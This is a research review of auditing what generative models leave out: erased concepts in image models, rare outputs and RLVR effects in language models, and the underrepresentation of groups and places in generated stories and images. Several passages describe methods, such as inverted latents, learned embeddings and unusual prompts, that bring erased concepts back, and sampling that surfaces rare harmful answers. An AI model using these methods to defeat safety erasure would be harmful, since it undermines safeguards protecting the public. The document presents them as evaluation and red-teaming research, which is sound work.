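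Another of their experiments suggests that this may be happening. They searched for several latents that led to the same image, starting each search from an unrelated photograph. They found at least ten for each image and argued that this makes full erasure even harder. On average, the latents for a Van Gogh image had a cosine similarity of 0.42, and those for a tench 0.31. These values are much higher than chance would produce, since two random latents of this size would almost always have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. The similarity could come from traces of the picture or from the inversion procedure.

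The study shows convincingly that someone with full access to a model can make it output a church after the concept has been erased, but not that the model would ever generate one from random noise. Every model tested had also learned to generate churches before the erasure. Repeating the test on a model trained without any images of churches would show how much of the result comes from inversion alone.

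### Other ways to look for an erased concept

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways concept erasure could work. With *avoidance*, the model still has the knowledge, but the prompt no longer leads to it. With *removal*, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept from any input. An ordinary prompt can't show which has happened, because a diffusion model will produce a coherent picture even for a string of random letters.

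They applied several tests to models that had each had one of ten objects or three art styles erased. One test used example images to learn a new text embedding for the erased concept. Another searched for unusual prompts that bring the concept back. A third had the erased model finish an image after the original model had run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in the resulting images. The last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

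| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Unusual prompt | Unfinished picture | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

One failed search is weak evidence that a concept is gone. All four erasure methods look successful with ordinary prompts. RECE also appears to have nearly removed the concept when tested only with unusual prompts, but a learned embedding brought it back in more than half of the images. STEREO withstood both kinds of search but then often finished the picture of the erased concept. In some cases, after the other searches had failed, a church reappeared only when Lu and colleagues added extra noise between the denoising steps.

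The learned embedding avoids the main problem with inverted latents because the model combines it with fresh random noise each time, so the starting latent contains no picture. UCE's model still draws the concept 71.2% of the time under these conditions, so it must have kept much of its ability to draw it. Results from the unfinished picture are harder to interpret because the picture already contains part of the concept. That alone isn't enough to bring the concept back, since the gradient ascent model started from the same kind of pictures and rarely finished them correctly. But that model had also become worse at drawing unrelated things, so it may have been bad at finishing pictures in general.

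Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared learned embeddings and inverted latents on the same models. They erased ten everyday things, such as airplanes and cats, with three methods, and used an object detector to check whether each thing reappeared. The erased things reappeared in 15.0% to 26.5% of images with ordinary prompts, depending on the method, in 56.0% to 91.1% with learned embeddings, and in 92.9% to 94.9% with inverted latents and an empty prompt.

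The last result, though the most dramatic, is the weakest evidence of what the models retained. Weng and colleagues write that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". Their defense replaces part of the latent with fresh noise early in the denoising, in the area where the object is about to appear. This cut the highest rates to between 35.1% and 54.4%, as one would expect if the latent had been supplying much of the picture. The results for learned embeddings are better evidence that the models retained the concepts, and they also show differences between the methods. Receler, which trains the model to resist prompts designed to bring the concept back, has the lowest figure, 56.0%.

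### Access to the model, and what each result supports

Inversion usually requires the model's weights. A GAN search needs to calculate how each change to the input affects the image, and diffusion inversion needs the network's noise estimate at every step. Weng and colleagues also tested a way around this, in which they inverted the image with the original, unerased model and gave the resulting latent to the erased one. With an empty prompt, the erased thing reappeared in 57.3% to 95.2% of images. But the auditor still needs a closely related open model and some way to supply a latent to the one under test, and a website that accepts only text prompts doesn't offer that. (Language models don't need inversion for this purpose, because an auditor with access to their probabilities can score a given text directly.)

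Most of this evidence also comes from GANs and from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. The logic applies to newer generators, but the success rates may differ.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reconstruction from a GAN, with a search that reliably recovers the model's own outputs | The generator probably can't produce this image | The search may work less well on rare images |
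| Poor reconstruction from a diffusion model | The image may be unlike most of the model's output | Numerical errors may have grown during the reconstruction |
| Good reconstruction from an unlikely latent | The network can output the image if someone supplies the right input, but normal sampling would almost never do so | The search may have had enough freedom to reproduce almost anything |
| Good reconstruction from a likely latent | For a GAN, if the search changed only z, the generator can produce the image. For a diffusion model, it may be able to. Neither result shows how often | A diffusion latent can have a typical length and still contain the picture |

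## How unlikely a missing output is in a language model

An auditor can compute the probability a language model assigns to any given text, instead of searching for an input that produces it. Without truncation, that probability is never zero, so the auditor measures how rarely the model would write the text.

### Scoring a given text

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products soon become too small for a computer to store, so auditors add logarithms instead:

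log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Suppose an auditor asks a model to name an animal that lives by rivers and scores the answer "An otter." Its three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.02 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −1.20, −3.91 and −0.69, which sum to −5.81, so the answer has a probability of about 0.003. The auditor gets this figure by running the text through the model once, without drawing any samples.

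The score has to reflect the sampling settings. If top-p sampling removes "otter", the probability of the whole answer becomes zero. An auditor who used the untruncated probabilities would report 0.003 for an answer that users can never get. But the zero applies only to this wording, because top-p sampling might keep "otter" after a longer description of the animal. The model cannot express an idea only if truncation removes at least one token from every text that expresses it.

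The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and in long answers each wording adds very little to that sum. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the exact text has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even if the model gives some version of that answer every time. An auditor who adds up the probabilities of the wordings they can think of gets only a lower bound on the idea's probability. Scoring therefore works best for short answers, such as a name.

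### How many draws a rare output needs

For longer answers, the auditor can sample outputs and run a detector on them that recognizes the idea in any wording. If each sample has a probability p of containing the idea, the auditor needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (the rule of three). If p is one in a million, that is about three million samples. One million samples would give only a 63% chance, even though the expected number of appearances is one.

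Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rare harmful answers by sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if none did. For Olmo 3 7B, only 17.9% of requests had a response flagged as harmful, which suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was far lower than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

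They also used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A response that the original is 200 times less likely to write than the altered model counts as 1/200 of a response. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An auditor could look for any rare subject this way, given a detector for the subject and a version of the model that favors it. But the estimate will usually be too low if the altered model almost never uses some of the original's wordings.

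Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a request could shift the probability of an output by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to what users will see. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures the probability for many prompts and extrapolates from the highest values to untested prompts.

### Estimating rare outputs over random prompts

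*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate how often a random prompt leads a model to output a chosen token. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the prompt is random. The prompts are strings of random tokens of a given type, such as English words or hexadecimal characters.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight types of prompt. To find the true probabilities, it ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each type, then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed a given target token.

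One approach, importance sampling over prompts, favors prompts likely to produce the target and corrects for this with weights. The other, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimates how often that activity would go far enough to produce the target, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that actually produces it. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recording into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

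Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and QLD also beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces the output. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a kind of scrambled code. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating it as random.

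This ranking depends partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real auditor wouldn't have those true probabilities. Their penalty stays finite for an estimate of zero without any adjustment, and a setting controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They also tested a new method that breaks the rare event into easier stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target, then copies and varies them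 for the next. If one in ten survives each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

On the same benchmark, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better.

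In an audit of absences, false zeros are the most dangerous error because they look like proof that the model never produces something. None of these methods is ready for auditing a chatbot. The tests used tiny models, random strings and single-token outputs, and the internal states that the extrapolation methods construct may not correspond to any real prompt. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the standard error of the estimated probability is about half the probability itself.

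### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A tiny probability is hard to interpret alone, partly because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. An auditor can remove most of this length effect by scoring the same text under two versions of a model. If the later version gives a text about otters a thousandth of its earlier probability, the training between the two versions made that text less likely. The model might still write about otters as often as before, but in a different style.

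Problems with checkable answers avoid this difficulty because every correct solution counts, whatever its wording. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) also trains models on such problems. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers compare the model before and after training using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

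Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, logic, science, programming and factual questions. On the leg_counting task, the RLVR model ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, and its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%, a loss that comparing only first attempts would have missed.

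Most losses were smaller. Across six pairs of models, the trained version still solved 93 to 99% of the questions its starting model had solved, and newly solved questions made up at most 2% of its successes. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Training did expand what ProRL could solve on three tasks (arc_1d, boxnet and graph_color_vertex20), where it stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts shown. On another set of graph-coloring problems, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

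Chance explains some of the gains and losses. If two models each solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each makes 4,096 attempts, there is a 47% chance that exactly one succeeds. But chance alone shouldn't produce more than three losses for every gain. Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks cover only the final answer, and a model that guesses many different numbers may eventually give the right number of legs. The trained models' answers were less varied, so guessing would help them less.

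Wu and colleagues also scored solutions written by other models, using *perplexity*, which is exp(−average log probability per token) and is lower for more likely texts. For contest problems that only the starting model solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. With that increase, a 1,000-token text would be about 10⁹⁶ times less likely under ProRL. But perplexity also rose on problems that neither model solved, from 8.76 to 14.91, so the change may partly reflect style.

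### Why training loses rare solutions

RLVR commonly compares a small group of attempts at each problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, 98.4% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. Every attempt in such a group gets a reward of zero, and because the training signal depends on differences from the group's average, it is zero too. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model favor its usual approaches, so the rare solution can disappear before the model gets a reward for it. In Zhou's experiments, the losses were concentrated on problems that the starting model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its starting version on those problems preserved more of the solutions.

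Other kinds of training need not have this effect. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same problems in two ways, with RLVR and on written solutions. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, the model trained with RLVR scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the one trained on written solutions scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR model scored 55.1%, below the starting model's 63.2%, while the model trained on written solutions scored 66.9%.

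### Results that disagree

Several later studies found larger gains in the range of problems a model can solve. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models wrote formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts, the RLVR model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved three contest problems that neither the starting model nor an ordinary RLVR version could.

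Other studies found that reinforcement learning let models solve few new problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the scores. Yang drew more samples or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only a trained model seemed to solve, and confirmed just 3.5% of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the starting model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

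The disagreement is partly about what counts as unsolved. For each number of attempts, the table shows the highest success rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no successes.

| Study | Attempts per problem | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | 8 | 31% |
| *KARL* | 16 | 17% |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 1.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, largest number used | 16,384 | 0.02% |

The *KARL* result is thus weak evidence that training created a new ability. *AuXSpec* has stronger evidence, but the trained model's lead over the starting model was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. It also used a low temperature and top-p sampling, which could have made some of the starting model's rare solutions impossible to sample.

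The training method also matters. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions, written by a stronger model, to problems near the limit of their ability, then applied RLVR. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used more detailed rewards to raise the frequency of one behavior from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, after ordinary rewards had failed. That behavior was rare at first but not missing, since 600 draws would probably have included it.

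Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a model can get most of the gain from training with less loss of variety. They let the starting model write each solution but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

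These studies suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and causes it to lose some rare solutions. On some tasks, RLVR can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, particularly with outside help.

### Can a model be valid and complete?

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether a generator can learn to produce everything valid and nothing invalid. In its setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. The generator knows that the true language is on a possibly infinite list of candidates, but not which one it is. It sees random valid examples, and every valid string has some chance of appearing. As examples accumulate, the generator should achieve *consistency*, meaning that it outputs only valid strings, and *breadth*, meaning that it can output every valid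 string it hasn't seen.

Suppose the strings are integers. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others contains every integer from some lower limit upward. If the smallest example so far is −40, the true language may stop there or continue downward forever. A generator that outputs only positive numbers is always valid but lacks breadth, and one that outputs −41 may be wrong. More examples will not settle the question if the language has no lower limit, because there will always be a smallest number so far.

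The proof, in outline, is as follows:

1. Suppose a generator eventually achieves both consistency and breadth. It can then output exactly the valid strings that it hasn't seen.
2. For any generator that writes one token at a time, a procedure exists for deciding whether it could output a given string.
3. This procedure, combined with the list of examples seen, would therefore show whether any string is valid.
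4. A learner could use that information to work out which candidate is the true language.
5. For many lists of candidates, including the one in the example, earlier theorems show that no learner can do this from valid examples alone. Such a generator therefore can't exist for those lists.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that consistency alone is always achievable if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't remove the conflict, at least for generators whose output eventually stops changing. Telling the generator which examples are invalid does remove it. In the number example, learning that −41 is invalid would settle the question.

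The theorem doesn't imply that making a real model more accurate must make it less varied. Its main result assumes that training includes no invalid examples, but post-training often includes them, such as wrong answers that receive no reward. The theorem also concerns only which strings are possible, not how probable they are. An untruncated softmax gives every string some probability, including nonsense, so it has complete breadth but fails consistency. Even an invalid string with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ counts as a failure, though no user would ever see it. Kalavasis and colleagues use "mode collapse" for any lack of breadth, so a model that could produce every valid string but one would qualify.

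## Measuring underrepresented groups

A story about an American nurse usually gives the nurse a name and a gender, even if the prompt asked for neither. An auditor can use these unrequested details to find out which groups a model leaves out. The auditor writes prompts that mention no group, collects many outputs, labels each person in them, and compares each group's share with a benchmark such as its share of the population:

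representation ratio = share of people in the outputs / share of the benchmark

A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and 0.5 means half as much.

Suppose a group makes up 1.1% of the population but appears in none of 1,000 stories, each with one main character. If the model represented the group in proportion, the probability of this result would be 0.989^1000, or about 0.0016%. By the rule of three, the group's share of the model's stories is probably below 0.3%, so the ratio of that share to its population share is probably below 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27. Smaller groups need larger samples. For a group with 0.4% of the population, the same result would still allow a ratio of 0.75, and the auditor would need 7,500 stories with no member of the group to lower the bound to 0.1.

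### Names in half a million stories

The largest study of this kind is *Laissez-Faire Harms*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024). In late 2023 they collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They used 100 prompts for stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, without mentioning race, gender or sexual orientation. Half the prompts were "power-neutral" and described either one successful person (such as a student who excels in math) or two equals (such as siblings who go shopping). The other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who helps a struggling student.

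Most characters had only a first name, so Shieh and colleagues estimated race from the first name. For each name, they found the share of real people with that name who belong to each group, then averaged these shares over all the characters. A character named Maria, for example, counts as 72.3% Latino. Most of the shares came from Florida's voter records, where 27 million people had stated their race. The records had no separate categories for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander voters, so for those groups they used the countries of people with Wikipedia biographies.

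In the power-neutral stories, White characters had median ratios of 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the setting. For racial minorities, the medians ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in the work stories. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and couples other than a man and a woman had ratios of 0.04 to 0.28. The White figures are slightly too high because the voter records are 63.9% White while the country is 59.3% White, so names drawn at random from the records would give a ratio of about 1.08.

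The figure of 0.66 makes Pacific Islanders look only mildly underrepresented. But the stories contained almost no names with more than a 24% likelihood of belonging to a Pacific Islander, and almost none with more than a 10% likelihood of belonging to a Native American. Both results can be true because the ratio uses an average. If every character were named John, and 0.26% of real Johns were Pacific Islanders, the ratio would be 0.26 / 0.4, or 0.65, even though no character would have a name likely to belong to a Pacific Islander.

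The lack of distinctive names is weaker evidence for Native Americans, because many real Native Americans have ordinary English first names. A fair test would compare the share of characters whose names pass the 10% threshold with the share of real people whose names do. A word search gives more direct evidence. Across all 500,000 stories, "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander", "Samoa" and "Chamorro" never described a character. "Native American" appeared in 109 stories, "Inuit" in 13 and "Navajo" in 8. A story can feature a Samoan character without saying so, but it is striking that none of the stories explicitly identifies one.

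In 2025 Shieh and colleagues published an extended abstract of the study, based on the same 2023 data. Later research has used newer models but different tasks. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found too many Asian and Pacific Islander characters in stories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. Because the study combined the two groups, Pacific Islanders could still be missing from the stories. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined the names that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, made up when asked who wrote academic papers. Their ethnic mix was close to that of real authors in the dataset, although DeepSeek produced Korean names 1.79 times as often as it should have. Neither study repeats the 2023 test, so they don't show whether the gaps it found have closed.

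### What a claim of erasure must specify

Calling a low measured ratio "erasure" adds the accusation that something ought to have been there. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that anyone making this claim needs to specify. The table applies them to Pacific Islanders in American stories.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what is missing | Pacific Islanders in the United States |
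| Object of analysis: where to look | Stories from prompts that mention no group |
| Background conditions: the wider pattern that the output should not repeat | A history of leaving Pacific Islanders out of American media |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The people who live in the United States |
| Alternative: what a better output would be | Stories in which 0.4% of characters are Pacific Islanders |
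| De-emphasis: how the output falls short of the alternative | Too few such characters, or none |

Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure by language technology. The papers often mentioned background conditions such as "existing power structures" without saying which groups held power over which others. They rarely stated what the better alternative would be, so Liu and colleagues often had to infer it from the measurements.

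One example Liu and colleagues discuss is a 2023 study of "geographic erasure" by Schwöbel and colleagues. It measured how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, and compared this with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why those two figures should match, when the nationalities of the model's users would be another reasonable benchmark. They also find it unclear whether the supposed victims are countries or the English speakers in them. The objection doesn't change the measured gap, but it means the gap alone can't establish erasure.

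### Places an image model knows but leaves out

An image model may be able to draw a place when a prompt names it but never show it otherwise. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) tested this in *AI's Blind Spots*, using street scenes from FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They generated 150 images for each US state, each state capital and the general prompt "USA", then measured the Fréchet distance between sets of image embeddings. The states formed sensible groups, with FLUX's images of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah falling together, for instance. But the "USA" images were much closer to those of some states than others. The distance was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii with FLUX, and 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona with Stable Diffusion.

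Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the prompt "USA" produces a metropolitan stereotype that leaves out deserts, tropical places and small towns. That is plausible, but some of the rankings don't fit. California and Florida both have huge cities, yet they were among the five states farthest from FLUX's "USA" images. Saint Paul was the second-farthest state capital, although it is part of a large metropolitan area and its state, Minnesota, was the fourth-closest.

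The distances also can't show that a place is absent, because even a perfectly proportional set of American scenes would be far from a set that showed only Hawaii. A better test would measure how well the "USA" images cover each state's images.

The models also depicted some places inaccurately. FLUX generated European-looking buildings for three small state capitals (Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre), and Stable Diffusion generated ancient Greek architecture for Olympia, Washington.

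Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, looked at variety within countries. They generated 160,000 images of ten everyday things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries, using three versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev. A vision-language model answered questions about each image, such as what kind of road it showed, and rated the wealth and state of repair on a scale of 1 to 5. For each question, they calculated

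diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

where exp(H) is the effective number of different answers, calculated in the same way as Hill-Shannon diversity. The score is 0 if every image gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common.

Generated pictures for India, Nigeria and Colombia had an average wealth rating of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. About 77% of the car pictures for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 99% of Egyptian houses out of stone. Some gaps were the same everywhere, such as a lack of backless chairs. Newer models tended to produce less varied pictures.

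The diversity score measures how evenly the answers are spread, not whether they are right. With two possible answers, a country whose images show 85% paved roads and one whose images show 85% dirt roads would both score 0.53, regardless of their real roads. Basu and colleagues therefore also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs from many countries. The real photographs had more varied objects (0.60, against 0.44 for generated images) and more varied states of repair (0.61 against about 0.34). But they were about as varied in wealth as the generated images, so the models' low wealth score of about 0.35 isn't good evidence that their images show less variety in wealth than exists in reality.

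The wealth ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But this check excluded Nigeria, one of the three countries with the lowest ratings, because Basu and colleagues couldn't find participants there.

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could draw 300 foods, garments, buildings and other cultural items from 64 countries. They added information to the prompt in stages. For "banku", a Ghanaian dish, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also described banku as one, and it looked generic rather than Ghanaian.

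One score measures how closely images made from an item's name match images made from its category. Pierogi scored 0.83 against "dumpling" and banku scored 0.49, which suggests that the model represented pierogi better. But a model would also score well if it drew every unfamiliar dish as an ordinary dumpling.

Rege and colleagues also asked three people from each country to rate the pictures. None of the automatic scores had a rank correlation much above 0.5 with these ratings. When people rated from 1 to 5 how likely the scene was to be found in their country, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 2.99 and the much older version 1.5 averaged 2.72. Yet in general comparisons of image quality, people would prefer the newer version about 93% of the time. Image quality has therefore improved much more than cultural coverage.

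### Present but flattened

A group can appear often and still get a narrow range of roles. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of models' outputs, treats underrepresentation and narrow portrayal as two problems. Models tend to produce majority groups when a prompt leaves identity open, and their text about minorities tends to be more uniform.

The school stories collected by Shieh and colleagues show why a representation ratio can't measure both how often a group appears and what roles it is given. Characters named Maria appeared 550 times in 75,000 power-neutral stories. In the 75,000 stories that paired a star student with a struggling one, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times (18% of the stories). Maria and Juan together would bring the Latino share of struggling students to at least 16%, not far below the 19% Latino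 share of the population. An auditor who looked only at the ratio for struggling students might conclude that the models represented Latinos fairly well.

Shieh and colleagues therefore calculate a *subordination ratio*, a group's share of the subordinate roles divided by its share of the dominant ones. The ratio for Maria is about 37. They also read the stories about the rarest groups. Of the 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit person, 12 were about a sick patient. Eighteen of the 19 stories with a Native American in the dominant role were about teaching an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

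*Unequal Voices* (2025) measures flattening in stories about queer characters by comparing their topics with those of stories about other groups. It also tests how easily a classifier can tell which identity the prompt specified. If queer characters had the same range of lives as everyone else, the identity would often be hard to tell. The paper treats some differences as reasonable, since a prompt about discrimination against queer people may well produce more stories about misgendering.

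A model can flatten a culture in its stories even when it can answer factual questions about that culture correctly. In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India checked stories by six models and found frequent errors about local customs and food, especially for lesser-known regions. But when *TALES* turned these errors into factual questions, the models answered them surprisingly well.

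### Choosing the benchmark

The same output can overrepresent or underrepresent a group, depending on the benchmark. Suppose 12% of the software developers in a model's stories are Asian. The table's benchmarks are the US population and occupation figures that Shieh and colleagues list, equal shares for their seven racial groups, and an invented figure for the training data.

| Benchmark | Asian share | Representation ratio |
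|---|---|---|
| US population | 6.3% | 1.90 |
| Parity among seven groups | 14.3% | 0.84 |
| Training data (invented) | 20% | 0.60 |
| US software developers | 36.4% | 0.33 |

The population is a natural benchmark for a story about "an American", because the prompt doesn't favor any group. Shieh and colleagues chose the census to measure omission beyond existing inequalities in particular jobs and school subjects. They regard it as a low standard, since a model could reasonably show neglected groups more often than their share of the population. But a model with users in many countries has no single population to match. Even within one country, the benchmark could count people or places. About 80% of Americans live in urban areas, so mostly urban pictures of the "USA" might reflect where people live but underrepresent the country's rural land.

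Parity, which gives every group an equal share, makes small groups more visible than proportional representation does. A model that matched the census would put a Pacific Islander in only four of every 1,000 stories. GeoDiv uses a form of parity, giving its highest score to images spread evenly over all five levels of wealth. But parity targets depend on how the auditor defines the categories. If "Asian" were split into Chinese, Indian and Filipino, the combined target for those three groups would be three times that of any other group.

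Training data are the best benchmark for checking whether the model added to an imbalance, as in the comparison of generated engineers with captioned photographs. But they are a poor guide to what the model should produce, because a group missing from the data would have a target of zero. Most companies also keep their training data secret.

The setting matters most when the prompt implies one. A medical case about a disease should reflect who gets it. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of AI-written teaching cases, uses real prevalence as its benchmark and found that models often overrepresented stereotyped groups. The objection to this benchmark is that it can preserve an injustice. If few women work as software developers because of discrimination, a model that matches the workforce will keep showing few women in that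 job.

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers in 2024 because it enforced diversity whatever setting the user had asked for. A population or parity benchmark would have rated those pictures above a historically accurate set, which would have almost no Black soldiers.

Other corrections have overshot. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the castes in GPT-4's stories about Indian birth rituals with census figures for four states. The higher "General" castes appeared too often in all four. Asking for additional stories improved the balance in Rajasthan, but in Odisha it produced too many people from two disadvantaged categories and too few from a third.

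An auditor should compare a group's share of the outputs with its share of the setting the prompt specifies, or of the relevant population if the prompt doesn't specify one. Parity between groups is a reasonable benchmark if the model's developer has chosen equal visibility as a goal. Comparisons with the training data should be made separately, to investigate causes. If a finding reverses under another defensible benchmark, the auditor should report both results.

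### Errors in the labels and the benchmark

Names are unreliable labels even when the reference data are good, as the study of North Carolina voters showed. The reference data can also leave out the group being measured. The Wikipedia list that Shieh and colleagues used for Pacific Islander names covers Samoa, Guam and Fiji but not Hawaii, so it provides little information about Native Hawaiian names.

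An auditor can label people in pictures only by how they look. Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and found that most relied on demographic stand-ins such as nationality, gender and skin tone. Appearance is a poor guide to nationality, and religion and sexual orientation often have no visible sign. False alarms can also hide a group's absence, as in the otter example. If an auditor wrongly labels 1% of images as showing a group that makes up 1.1% of the population, the group's ratio will be about 0.9 even if the model never depicts it.

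The benchmark may have no figure for a group. The 2022 census data had no Middle Eastern or North African category, so Shieh and colleagues used the group's share of Wikipedia biographies. These cover the whole world, not just the United States, but the resulting error partly cancels because the name likelihoods came from the same biographies.

The benchmark for non-binary couples is weaker. It takes the roughly 2% of people who described their sexual orientation as "something else" in a government survey and divides them equally among three kinds of couple. Sexual orientation isn't the same as a partner's gender, so the ratio of 0.04 for couples with two non-binary partners is very uncertain. Undercounting is a smaller problem. Even the 5.64% undercount of Native Americans on reservations would only lower a ratio of 0.27 to about 0.25.

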